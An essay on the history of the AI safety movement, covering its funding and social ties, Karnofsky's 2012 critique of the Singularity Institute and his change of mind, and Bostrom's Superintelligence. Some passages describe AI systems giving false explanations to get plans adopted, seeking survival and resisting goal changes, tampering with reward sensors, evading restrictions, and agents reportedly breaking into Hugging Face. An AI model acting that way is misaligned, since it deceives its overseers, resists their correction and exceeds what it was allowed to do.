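Torres describes the movement's vision of the future as the work of "almost entirely" white men at elite universities and in Silicon Valley. The crowd at one of its protests, outside Anthropic's office in March 2026, was mostly male and nearly all white, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Some members reply that the community welcomes people who fit in nowhere else. Joseph, an Indian American who had felt out of place at school, at first found it freeing, although the Bloomberg article about her also reports allegations of abuse. Others agree with the critics and are trying to widen the membership. In July 2026 nearly 60 online video makers moved to Berkeley for a month-long camp about AI risk, which MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, partly funded. Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us* describes the camp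 as a bet that video makers could reach people whom years of blogging had not.

The institute depended on a few donors from its early accounts onward, and the field still does, though the sums are larger. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving alone had spent more than $205 million on organisations working on advanced AI since January 2024. In Vanguardia's *Un antiguo hotel muestra el auge de la tecnorreligión de Silicon Valley*, the anthropologist Mollie Gleiberman said that the rationalists and effective altruists had built a large, well-funded system to spread and validate their own ideology. The risk of relying on so few donors became obvious in 2022, when FTX went bankrupt and its Future Fund dissolved within a year of making its first grants. The usual reply is that nobody else would fund the work. US government agencies have had little interest in alignment research, and effective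 altruists funded it because they took the problem seriously early. That explains how the dependence arose, but it doesn't justify grantees keeping quiet about it. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum posts suggesting that people avoid mentioning a project's links to effective altruism. Transformer does disclose that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

The personal connections are just as close. METR, which tests advanced AI models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. The center's founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI, later led safety work at a US government AI body, and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, researchers must earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. David Krueger, an AI professor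 at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual academic venues, and one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to AI safety reinvent existing methods.

The defence of these close ties is that the field was tiny for most of its history and now has to move fast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Universities also have dense networks, including many academic couples. Speed is a good reason to post results online without waiting for a journal, but strangers can read an online post as quickly as friends can, so the need for speed doesn't justify seeking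 criticism only from friends.

People inside the field disagree about which ties are the problem. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews with 17 safety experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024, which included a question about the community's mistakes. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, noticed that some experts wanted the field to be less insular, less theoretical and less extreme, while others wanted it to be more independent of the AI companies.

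Critics also say that AI safety takes attention from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and the treatment of badly paid workers who label data. Ahmed said in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that work based on the promise of AGI receives far more funding than work on everyday harms, and that about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of influential figures in AI came from AI safety. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 2,182 papers on AI safety and 4,226 on AI ethics at major venues between 2020 and 2025, so ethics researchers had places to publish, whatever their funding. But safety researchers mostly measured models against automated tests. Only about 1% of their papers studied people, and 0.8% used evidence from AI systems in real use.

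Commenting under the GiveWell post, Crowley gave the community's oldest reply, that if the whole future is at stake, even a small reduction in the risk could outweigh large benefits today. Another reader, Robert Daoust, answered that present suffering is certain, unlike the risk. Since then the risk has become less hypothetical. In 2024 Ahmed told policymakers that they were losing time on "speculative risks", but in July 2026 OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Skye Gunasekaran, who studies how AI agents work together, told a reporter that autumn that there were plenty of reasons for caution "without even talking about the end of the world". Such incidents strengthen the case for AI safety work, but they don't help people whom existing systems already treat unfairly.

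### The Bay Area in 2026

The rationalists' main meeting place is now Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley with five buildings. One is named after Thomas Bayes, the eighteenth-century mathematician whose theorem describes how to update beliefs on new evidence. Berkeley also has Constellation, a shared office and meeting place for safety researchers. Xataka's *El miedo a que la IA acabe con la humanidad* describes Constellation as the centre of a network that has influenced Anthropic's internal culture.

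In September 2026 the Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* profiled Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who had spent his early adulthood among London's rationalists before moving to Silicon Valley. He had just resigned from Anthropic and warned that the companies racing to build advanced AI were gambling with people's lives. Coxon said he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. They quickly spread his statements, and supporters of faster AI development saw a coordinated plot. The close network did help him to be heard, but that is not evidence that its members planned his resignation.

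The attention soon turned hostile. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that President Trump's allies were trying to make Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the face of AI "doomerism". A memo circulating in the White House portrayed effective altruism as a fringe, cultish movement. Official Defense Department accounts posted slogans against the movement, according to *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026). Noahpinion pointed out that effective altruists were probably the wrong target, since the people most preoccupied with AI safety were the rationalists.

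Around the same time, a couple of dozen people met for a picnic in a San Francisco park. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the organiser, Dony Christie, chose the park because it lies between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI, and he hoped their employees might meet there and work out a deal. One guest wanted better cybersecurity and international cooperation, and another wanted all advanced AI development to stop. A third, Matthew Khoriaty, had recently turned down a job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 a year for a fellowship at an AI safety charity that paid a third as much. Without adjusting for inflation, the fellowship paid slightly more than the Singularity Institute paid its president in 2011.

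## GiveWell's refusal to recommend the Singularity Institute, and its reversal

In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell told the Singularity Institute's staff that he accepted many of their controversial premises but was far from convinced that they had the right team or approach. The staff mentioned that Jaan Tallinn, the Skype programmer who had become one of the institute's main donors, had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas and had found none. Karnofsky thought a conversation with Tallinn might help, and the two spoke by phone on 10 May. Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic ten years later, joined the call.

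GiveWell looked for charities with proven, cost-effective programmes that could grow. The institute was nothing like that, but GiveWell's readers kept asking about it. Karnofsky declined to recommend it in 2012, but by 2016 he was directing large grants to AI safety, including one to the institute. He explained his reasons publicly each time, so we can check what a careful outsider got right and wrong.

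### The call with Jaan Tallinn

Karnofsky asked whether the institute had produced anything likely to make AI safe. According to the transcript that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited together, Tallinn thought its main contribution was pointing out the problem. He hoped it would develop tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut an AGI down if it began behaving abnormally. Karnofsky compared developing such tools to designing Facebook before people used the internet, or even before anyone had built a computer. In a later email, he argued more generally that if nobody can use a piece of knowledge until AGI is near, someone will probably have a much faster way of producing it by then.

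Tallinn admitted that it might be too early to build such tools. But he put the chance of humanity dying in an AGI disaster at 10% or more, and compared this to having a terminal disease. A dying patient looks for a cure even when the timing is not ideal, because doing nothing is worse. When Karnofsky suggested that the institute prove its abilities by selling something harmless, such as speech recognition software, Tallinn compared this to demanding that the cure also be useful for something else. The staff had given Karnofsky a different reason in February, which was that publishing general insights into AI could help other people build an unsafe one.

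The terminal-disease comparison gives a good reason to look for a cure, but it doesn't help a patient choose between unproven treatments. GiveWell faced that kind of choice, because it had to decide whether this particular institute deserved money.

Amodei doubted that the institute had described the problem correctly. He thought researchers at a company such as Google or Facebook might soon change everyone's idea of what an intelligent system is, and that "Friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were such vague concepts that they would most likely not apply at all to what actually happened. When Tallinn said that they were trying to defuse a bomb, Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or that it might look quite different from what they expected, and that trying to defuse it might set it off. Karnofsky added that people who know too little about bombs can't come up with ideas that will help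 the bomb squad, and should work on something else.

Tallinn, one of the institute's main donors, also said that it seemed to have enough funding for its current work. He wanted extra money to expand the search for answers. The staff had told Karnofsky much the same in February.

The two men exchanged emails for another six weeks. Tallinn gave AGI at least a 10% chance of arriving within two decades, and Karnofsky found that reasonable. But Karnofsky expected people working with more limited AI programs to make the institute's research obsolete first. If they didn't, he expected the first AGI to be a program that only gave advice. Tallinn thought this prediction depended on too many separate things all being true, and gave it less than a 10% chance. A year later Karnofsky made the same complaint about the institute.

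### The 2012 essay

In May 2012 Karnofsky (2012) published his case against the institute on LessWrong, after sending drafts to Luke Muehlhauser, its director, and to several others, including Amodei. He considered reducing extinction risks a promising cause for donors and planned to investigate it further, but he thought the institute's research would most likely have no effect on the risk of human extinction, and that any effect it did have would be harmful.

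Karnofsky began by arguing that even a "Friendly" AGI would be extremely dangerous. Suppose the institute designed an AI with goals it believed to be safe, wrote a formal argument for this, and had 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people check it. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if someone then switched on an all-powerful AI of this design. The programmers might have translated their values into code incorrectly, or chosen values with terrible, unforeseen consequences. The AI might also have a mistaken picture of the world, with errors that appeared only after it had begun to change things. Karnofsky quoted a LessWrong commenter, Wei Dai, who pointed out that cryptographers still make mistakes when they try to prove codes secure, despite decades of practice. Karnofsky thought complicated plans usually fail if people cannot test them and make corrections.

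Karnofsky preferred an alternative, "tool AI". A tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would best achieve some goal. The tool then reports the answer for a person to use, while the agent takes the action itself. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, but the driver can choose another. Karnofsky thought an AGI could work in the same way. It would have no aims of its own and so no reason to deceive anyone, and researchers could use it to study safety before anybody built an agent. He believed that practically all existing software could run as a tool, and accused the institute of encouraging a more dangerous design without explaining why an AGI would have to be an agent.

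Karnofsky also thought the institute's scenario was too specific. Its theory would matter only if AGI arrived in a sudden jump, before less general AI programs had changed the world or made people much better at studying the problem. It also assumed that programmers could make an AI intelligent without making its goals acceptable, but he saw little difference between the two tasks in ordinary software. As far as he knew, the makers of Watson, the quiz-show program, could judge its intelligence only by whether it gave the same answers as a well-informed person. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

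The rest of the essay criticised the organisation. Besides the theft and the time that staff spent on other things, Karnofsky objected to its lack of impressive supporters. The best known, Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, seemed to disagree with its views on AI, judging by their talks at the Singularity Summit. He also saw no evidence that the staff were unusually rational, though they and their supporters often implied it. He had read and enjoyed most of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, but compared them to good essays about basketball, which do not show that their author can play. He worried that people who think themselves more rational than everyone else will blame disagreement on their critics' poor reasoning and hire only those who already agree with them.

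Karnofsky advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money into a fund for future use. He thought withholding donations would probably help the institute's mission more than giving, partly because it would push the staff to improve.

### Pascal's mugging

Some supporters told Karnofsky that none of these faults mattered, because the institute's goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success would make it a good investment. Karnofsky called this a form of Pascal's mugging, a term the institute itself had introduced for the argument that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweighs everything else.

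The arithmetic shows both the appeal of the argument and its weakness. In replying to Karnofsky, Muehlhauser quoted Bostrom's estimate that an existential catastrophe would destroy the value of more than 10<sup>16</sup> human lives. If a donation had one chance in a trillion of preventing that loss, it would save at least 10,000 lives on average:

10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−12</sup> = 10<sup>4</sup>

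But nobody has evidence that can distinguish one chance in a trillion from one in a trillion trillion. With the smaller probability, the same donation would save one hundred-millionth of a life. The result depends almost entirely on a guess, and the promoter of any project could make a similar guess.

The institute's staff also rejected the argument, telling Karnofsky in 2011 that others might use it on their behalf but that they did not use it themselves. Like Tallinn, they thought a disaster was fairly likely. Karnofsky eventually accepted that they believed this. By 2016 he had found that leading staff at the institute and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute generally tried to justify probabilities of at least 1% or 10%.

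This makes the argument for working on AI risk much more respectable, but a disaster can have a 10% chance of happening while one more donation has only a minute chance of preventing it. Donors to cancer research face the same problem. They can deal with it by estimating what the whole field might achieve and what share of the work their money would buy, which gives them estimates they can debate.

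### The institute's replies

Muehlhauser accepted many of the complaints about the organisation, and had told Karnofsky so before the essay appeared. He said the institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements, and that developing commercial products would distract it from its main work. It had concentrated on building a community because, until very recently, it had lacked the money and the people for a serious research team. He thought such a team would need at least a few million dollars a year.

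Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky disputed Karnofsky's arguments about AI. Muehlhauser agreed that building a Friendly AI would be very hard, but thought that not trying would be worse. Yudkowsky asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that 100 careful experts would all miss something. He wrote that human values are complicated, but not infinitely so. He had never thought that a mathematical proof would guarantee safety, only that an AI able to rewrite itself would certainly be unsafe without one and might be safe with the right one.

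Yudkowsky replied that a tool AI would have to work out what its user wanted, predict the effects of many possible actions, choose a plan without checking every one, and explain its choice. Any of these steps could go wrong. The explanation might be impossible to check, as when a chess program recommends a move because it has searched billions of positions. If the programmers told it to prefer plans that users could understand and would like, it might give a false explanation that led them to carry out a plan it scored highly. He concluded that people would need experts in AI safety whichever design they chose.

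He also disputed Karnofsky's claim about ordinary software. A car applies stability control without waiting for the driver's approval, and a trading program buys and sells far too quickly for anyone to approve each order. Programmers often leave people out of such decisions because waiting for them is slow or expensive. Muehlhauser added that even if the first six teams to build an AGI built tools, a seventh could still build an agent.

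Tallinn had raised similar points in his emails. He and Karnofsky discussed a simple "master" program that would repeatedly ask an advisory AI what to do and carry out its advice. Tallinn warned that such a program could turn a harmless adviser into a powerful agent, and that competing groups would want to reduce the time their AI spent waiting for people. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps does not drive your car unless you connect it to the controls, and that connecting it was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

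Muehlhauser thought Karnofsky had misunderstood how little the institute's case assumed. As he saw it, the case was that machines will eventually do most tasks, that they may not do what people want, and that researchers can start work now to make this less likely. It didn't require a hard takeoff. Even without one, by the time people worked out how to write an AGI, they might have enough computers to quickly run billions of copies. This version of the case is easier to defend but less useful to a donor, because it supports paying somebody to study AI safety without showing that the institute's mathematics was the right place to start.

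The argument continued in person in October 2013, when Karnofsky, Amodei and the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. The institute, by then renamed MIRI, published a transcript (MIRI, 2014). Amodei asked whether a vision system built from neural networks would be unsafe inside a Friendly AI, since nobody could understand exactly what it was doing. Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with that, but not with using poorly understood methods in the parts of an AI that controlled how it modified itself. He also warned that 10,000 successful simulations might be weak evidence that the first attempt in the real world would succeed, because conditions would be different. Steinhardt doubted that developers needed to design the whole system around safety from the beginning. Muehlhauser himself thought the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive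 kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which would look very different from anything designed for safety from the start.

### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky gave his own account in September 2016, in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* and, at greater length, in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. When he first heard about AI risk in 2007, he felt unqualified to judge it, so he looked at what experts thought. He assumed that any important subject has a community of experts, and that if the relevant experts ignored the institute, they probably had strong counterarguments they hadn't bothered to write down. By 2012 his best guess was that these counterarguments had something to do with the difference between tools and agents.

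In 2013 GiveWell moved to San Francisco, where Karnofsky met more people who worked on AI. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's questions or afraid that discussing them would look unserious, and that these colleagues had no particular reasons for dismissing the danger. GiveWell started a brief investigation in January 2014. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, GiveWell's short overview of the subject, calls it plausible that people will develop software this century that can do many or even all of the mental tasks humans do. By June Karnofsky suspected that researchers were neglecting a problem they could usefully work on.

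The reception of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* later that year surprised Karnofsky most. He had skimmed it before publication and found its message very similar to the institute's, though clearer and more careful, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it attracted a lot of praise. Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks, agreed that giving AI the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky did not find the critics convincing, and none of the AI researchers among them used his argument about tools. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. Reports from a conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 finally persuaded him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

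If experts have no good answer to an argument, that is only weak evidence that the argument is right, especially if they have hardly thought about it. Karnofsky had stronger reasons for changing his mind, which came from machine learning. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. He saw that this might make agents easier to build than tools. He had also assumed that people could inspect an AI's reasoning, but deep neural networks made this look much harder.

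Karnofsky thought that his changing social circle had been a real but minor influence on him, though this is hard to judge about oneself. One of his housemates, Nick Beckstead, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. Early in 2016 Karnofsky's team asked 35 AI researchers with whom it had no strong relationship for a conversation, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and 25 agreed. Karnofsky reported in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that he had found fewer strong sceptics than he expected. But a few prominent researchers who he thought might be highly sceptical had declined to talk, and most of the others had not spent much time on the question.

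Karnofsky concluded that AI risk had no established field of experts. Nobody he knew of had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom or the relevant staff at MIRI. He said that new observations had changed his mind, and did not think that stubbornness or bad logic had held him back. The book's reception was one such observation, since he could not have seen it in 2012. But he could have looked for the missing counterarguments earlier. The researchers he eventually spoke to were mostly professors and senior staff at well-known laboratories, and a few dozen such conversations in 2011 would have taken very little effort.

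### Open Philanthropy enters the field

In May 2016 Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky now ran, announced that AI risk would be a major priority that year. Its staff chose causes by asking how important a problem was, how neglected it was, and whether more work was likely to help.

Open Philanthropy thought AI risk was important because of what it called transformative AI. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines this as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, though he was fully confident only in a figure of at least 1%. He feared that people would misuse it, or that it would pursue the wrong goal and cause a catastrophic accident. He thought such an accident was fairly unlikely, since people would try to prevent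 it, but that the stakes were high enough for it to matter.

Open Philanthropy considered the risks neglected because only a few organisations worked on them, and few of those organisations' staff had much experience of mainstream AI research. The only other large private funder it knew of was Elon Musk, who was by then concentrating on OpenAI.

Karnofsky had long doubted that anyone could do useful work so early. He now thought his Facebook comparison was much weaker if AI might arrive within 20 years, because researchers would probably still be using some of the methods they already had. He had also learned of technical problems that people could already study. One was reward hacking, in which a system whose task is to earn rewards might, for example, tamper with the sensor that records them instead of doing what its designers wanted. Even if early solutions proved useless, funding the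 work would train people who might be needed later. Twenty years did not seem a long time to build a field, since philanthropists had often waited decades for a new one to produce results.

He acknowledged that transformative AI might be more than a century away, that catastrophic accidents might be easy to prevent, and that publicity about the danger might lead governments to regulate too early. He also feared that his closest advisers and the effective altruists had formed an echo chamber. For the first year he mainly promised the time of senior staff, which was scarcer than money, because he saw few projects ready for a grant. The institute had faced a similar shortage of projects in 2011, and although far more money was available by 2016, there were still few obvious ways to spend it.

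Open Philanthropy had helped to fund research grants by the Future of Life Institute in 2015. Its first big grant of its own to AI safety research gave the University of California, Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years to open the Center for Human-Compatible AI under Russell. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) dates the grant to 29 August 2016. Open Philanthropy (2016) hoped that a centre at a major university would make AI safety a normal part of computer science and draw researchers into it. Russell did not plan to launch one without substantial new funding, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other donor likely to provide it soon. This is unusually direct evidence of a grant's effect. So that they could check their judgement later, the staff recorded a forecast of a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation.

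A few days later Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 for one year to MIRI, which Karnofsky had refused to recommend. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, but its reviewers were not impressed by MIRI's research. It made the smaller grant partly because it was unsure of this judgement, and partly to recognise that MIRI had been writing in depth about how to give AI the right values since 2001, when hardly anyone else was. Open Philanthropy's staff also thought that MIRI's undiplomatic style had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem. MIRI (2016) called this its largest grant so far and planned to use it, with other donations, to double its research team. The next year Open Philanthropy (2017) gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years.

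### The 2012 objections in 2026

Karnofsky's doubts about Friendly AI have held up well. No company can prove that its most capable AI systems are safe. Developers release one system after another and try to fix in each what went wrong with the last, rather than switching on an all-powerful AI with only a theory to rely on, as he most feared. Yudkowsky has become as gloomy as Karnofsky was. By the early 2020s, according to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI, DeepMind and several universities had people working on safety, and Yudkowsky was telling them that their clever solutions would fail.

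But there is little reason to spend less on the problem if safe AI is harder to build than the institute believed. And trial and error works only for mistakes that people notice and survive. Yudkowsky's warning about simulations still applies to any AI that behaves well in tests and then faces a situation the tests did not cover.

The prediction about tools has proved much less accurate. A chatbot that answers a question and leaves the user to decide what to do is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, and for a few years most people used the best AI systems this way. Developers then turned the same systems into agents by adding a program that repeatedly prompts the AI for its next action, carries out that action and returns the result. This is very close to the "master" program that Tallinn described in 2011, and it was easy to build. People wanted agents because, as Yudkowsky had argued, an AI that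 can work for hours is much less useful if somebody has to approve every step.

Karnofsky had considered that people might race to build agents, but he argued in 2012 that anyone so reckless would ignore safety research anyway. The companies that now sell agents employ safety researchers and use some of their methods, so he was too pessimistic about how such research might help.

None of this proves that he was wrong to think tools were safer. A program limited to giving advice could not by itself have broken into Hugging Face, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. But he wrongly expected that people would build only tools because they were safer. He was also right to question the institute's assumption that an AGI would have a single built-in goal. Nobody writes such a goal into a language model, which learns by predicting large amounts of text and then from further training on what its developers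 want, but it can still act on its own and cause harm.

Whether the institute's scenario was too specific depends on how broadly one reads it. So far AI has improved through a series of better systems, without the sudden jump that Karnofsky thought the scenario required, and nobody has used a complete mathematical theory of Friendliness to build one of them. As he predicted, AI programs that can prove difficult theorems might quickly redo some of the institute's early mathematics. But people already rely on AI whose safety they do not fully understand, so better tools for studying the problem did not arrive well before the problem itself.

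Karnofsky's stronger claim was that the distinction between good and bad goals would probably come to seem meaningless or unimportant. Instead, under the name of alignment, it has become a central concern of the leading AI companies. His remark about Watson was partly right, because the training that makes a language model helpful also teaches it a good deal about what people want. But developers still find capable systems that cheat on their tasks or evade restrictions, so a system can be intelligent without behaving well. Karnofsky left up to a 10% chance that the distinction would matter, so the outcome doesn't prove his estimate wrong, but a donor who had accepted it would have been badly prepared for 2026.

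### The problem and the organisation

Karnofsky's view of the institute was sounder than his view of AI. Muehlhauser had agreed with many of the essay's complaints before it came out, and by 2016 Karnofsky thought MIRI was better run. Open Philanthropy was by then convinced that the risk from AI was serious, but it still had strong reservations about MIRI's research. This fits what Karnofsky said in 2012, that a donor should not support an organisation merely because it is the only one working on an important cause.

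Karnofsky's tests were weaker. He looked for patents, profitable inventions and famous supporters, but the institute was best at noticing a neglected problem early and persuading other people to take it seriously, which none of these tests would have revealed. Tallinn had named this as the institute's most important contribution during the 2011 call. In 2016 Karnofsky agreed, describing the community's concern with AI as a case of early insight.

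But by 2012, donors had already paid for much of that achievement. Further donations would have funded what the institute did next, mostly mathematical research, and it is much less clear that this was a good use of money. Karnofsky's essay did not ruin the institute, whose income in 2012 was roughly the same as in 2011, even excluding proceeds from asset sales.

The more serious mistake was probably the delay in looking for other organisations to fund. Karnofsky called existential risk a promising cause in 2012, but GiveWell did not start investigating AI until 2014, and large grants came only in 2016. He had advised donors to save their money for better organisations in the future, but the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford was already a candidate. Bostrom was there writing the book that would help change Karnofsky's mind.

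## Superintelligence and the Puerto Rico conference: academic acceptance in 2014 and 2015

Nick Bostrom's arguments about AI were close to the Singularity Institute's, but he made them as an Oxford philosopher with a long record of academic publications. His book *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014. Within about a year, leading AI researchers had met to discuss the danger and signed a public letter about AI safety, and 37 teams had won grants to work on it.

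### An institute with a very broad subject

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist. Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million that year, then the largest gift in the university's history, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024). A small part of the gift paid for Bostrom and a few colleagues for three years. On its first website, the institute said it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects".

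In its first years, the Future of Humanity Institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. One of them, Anders Sandberg, later wrote its history. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) describes an early agenda in which AI was one subject among many. The first major project, which had European Union funding, was about the ethics of human enhancement, such as using technology to improve memory or concentration. The researchers also studied whether people could one day copy a human brain into a computer, and why astronomers see no sign of aliens. Overcoming Bias began there as a group blog and later became the personal blog of Robin Hanson, a research associate. Eliezer Yudkowsky spoke at the institute's 2008 conference on global catastrophes.

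Up to 2016, about 60% of the institute's money came from Martin's school at Oxford, 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20% from private donors. The sums Sandberg lists total a little over £4 million, or less than £400,000 a year, not far from what the Singularity Institute spent in 2010. Much of this money came with conditions. Amlin, for example, wanted to know whether insurers who all rely on the same catastrophe models might all fail together. A member of the institute wrote on LessWrong that it had too little private money and had to seek academic grants, which forced staff to do less important work.

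So the Oxford institute could have used unrestricted donations right away to move existing staff onto AI, whereas the Singularity Institute had no immediate plans for more money in 2011. Donors who cared about AI safety but doubted the Singularity Institute probably overlooked a better opportunity.

The institute turned to AI gradually. Bostrom began a general book on existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on AI kept growing until it became a separate book. In January 2011 he circulated an early manuscript at a conference where Demis Hassabis, a founder of the new AI company DeepMind, gave a talk. The institute hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on technical AI safety. Stuart Russell, the textbook author, gave the main address at another of the institute's conferences in September 2013 and later became the book's most important supporter among AI researchers.

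The institute's plans in 2006 included little about AI safety. Sandberg concludes that long-term funding with few conditions is worth more than a large amount of money. Bostrom's book is a good example, because he could pursue one chapter for five years. But donors can't expect many unplanned chapters to turn out so well.

### What *Superintelligence* argued

Bostrom had long defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. The book considers several ways to create one, including brain copying and biological enhancement, but is mostly about AI. Bostrom described the speed of an intelligence explosion with a simple equation:

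rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once an AI does most of the work of improving itself, each gain in its ability adds to the effort behind the next. Progress then speeds up unless recalcitrance rises at least as quickly. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was less likely than a fast or moderate one. The equation shows what people disagree about, but it couldn't settle the disagreement because nobody had measured either quantity for an AI that improves itself.

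If one project got far enough ahead, its AI might be able to take control of the world, so the AI's goals would matter enormously. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. It is a reply to people who expect a very intelligent machine to become kind, as Yudkowsky did around 2000. Bostrom also argued that AIs with quite different goals would seek some of the same things, such as survival, more resources and protection from anyone trying to change their goals. This idea, which he called instrumental convergence, built on an earlier argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro.

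An AI might also satisfy its instructions in a way its makers would hate, which Bostrom called perverse instantiation. Burden et al. give the example of a system that solves world hunger by killing anyone who becomes hungry.

Bostrom divided the remedies into limiting what an AI can do and shaping which goals it has. Developers could cut an AI off from the internet, for example, but he doubted that such limits would hold a superintelligence for long, so he wrote at length about which goals to give it. One candidate was Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". As Burden et al. point out, the proposal leaves open how much of humanity would have to agree.

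The book also answered Karnofsky's case for tool AI. Bostrom argued that a program that searched very powerfully for solutions could come up with dangerous plans even if nobody designed it as an agent.

Most of these ideas were already familiar to LessWrong readers. Bostrom's contribution was to organise them, separate the assumptions from one another and admit uncertainty, warning in the preface that many of his points were probably wrong.

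### Who agreed and who objected

*Superintelligence* became a New York Times bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and later co-founded OpenAI with Musk and others, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. Their praise brought the book many readers, but none of the three was an AI researcher, so it is weak evidence that the book's technical claims were right.

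Russell's agreement mattered more. In a comment on the website Edge in November 2014, he gave a short mathematical reason for concern that did not depend on an intelligence explosion. A system whose objective depends on only some of the things it can change will often push the others to extreme values if that improves its score even slightly. A car told only to reach the airport as quickly as possible would ignore its passenger's comfort and other people's safety. A more capable system can find more extreme solutions, so leaving something out of its objective is more dangerous.

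Andrew Ng, a leading deep learning researcher who was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, thought it was far too early to worry. In 2015 he compared working to stop AI from turning evil to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell later answered that a better comparison would be planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

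Karnofsky had made much the same objection in 2011. It is a good objection if AGI is centuries away, or if problems will develop slowly enough for people to deal with them as they appear. Ng assumed both in his comparison. But within a decade, alignment had become a central concern of the leading AI companies.

### The Puerto Rico conference

The physicist Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and several others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. Its first conference took place in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, with money and organisational help from Tallinn, the institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) names nearly 80 people in the group photograph.

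The organisers included Russell, all three founders of DeepMind (by then part of Google), senior researchers from Google and Microsoft, and Francesca Rossi, president of the main international AI conference. The presidents of such bodies gave the event a respectability that the Singularity Summit had lacked. Other guests were economists, lawyers and philosophers, along with much of the early AI safety community, including Yudkowsky, Luke Muehlhauser and Hanson. Ilya Sutskever, one of the three researchers behind the 2012 ImageNet result, also attended.

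Only one of the four main sessions, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", was about the community's central worry. The others covered the economic effects of AI, how and when people might create human-level AI, and law and ethics. Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and the computer scientist Bart Selman spoke at the intelligence explosion session on the second afternoon. Yudkowsky then sat on a panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind and Vernor Vinge, whom Martin Rees had once placed on the visionary fringe. The broad programme probably made it easier for researchers to attend without seeming to endorse the most extreme scenario.

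The organisers kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission, saying they wanted a candid discussion. Karnofsky had found that some AI researchers avoided the subject because they feared looking unserious, and having reporters there would have made that fear worse. The organisers did not publicise the conference until it was over, but most speakers later released their slides.

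According to Pressenza, most of the AI researchers at the Puerto Rico conference guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060. The organisers had invited people interested in the question, so their guesses are a poor estimate of what the whole field believed. The conference is better evidence that respected researchers were now willing to discuss the danger with the people who had first raised it.

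### What the letter did and did not claim

The institute published an open letter that January. Its signatories included the founders of DeepMind and research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. They wrote that AI could bring enormous benefits and called for more research to make it "robust and beneficial", adding that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." An accompanying document listed possible research topics, including the effects of AI on jobs, computer security and ways to keep control of advanced systems.

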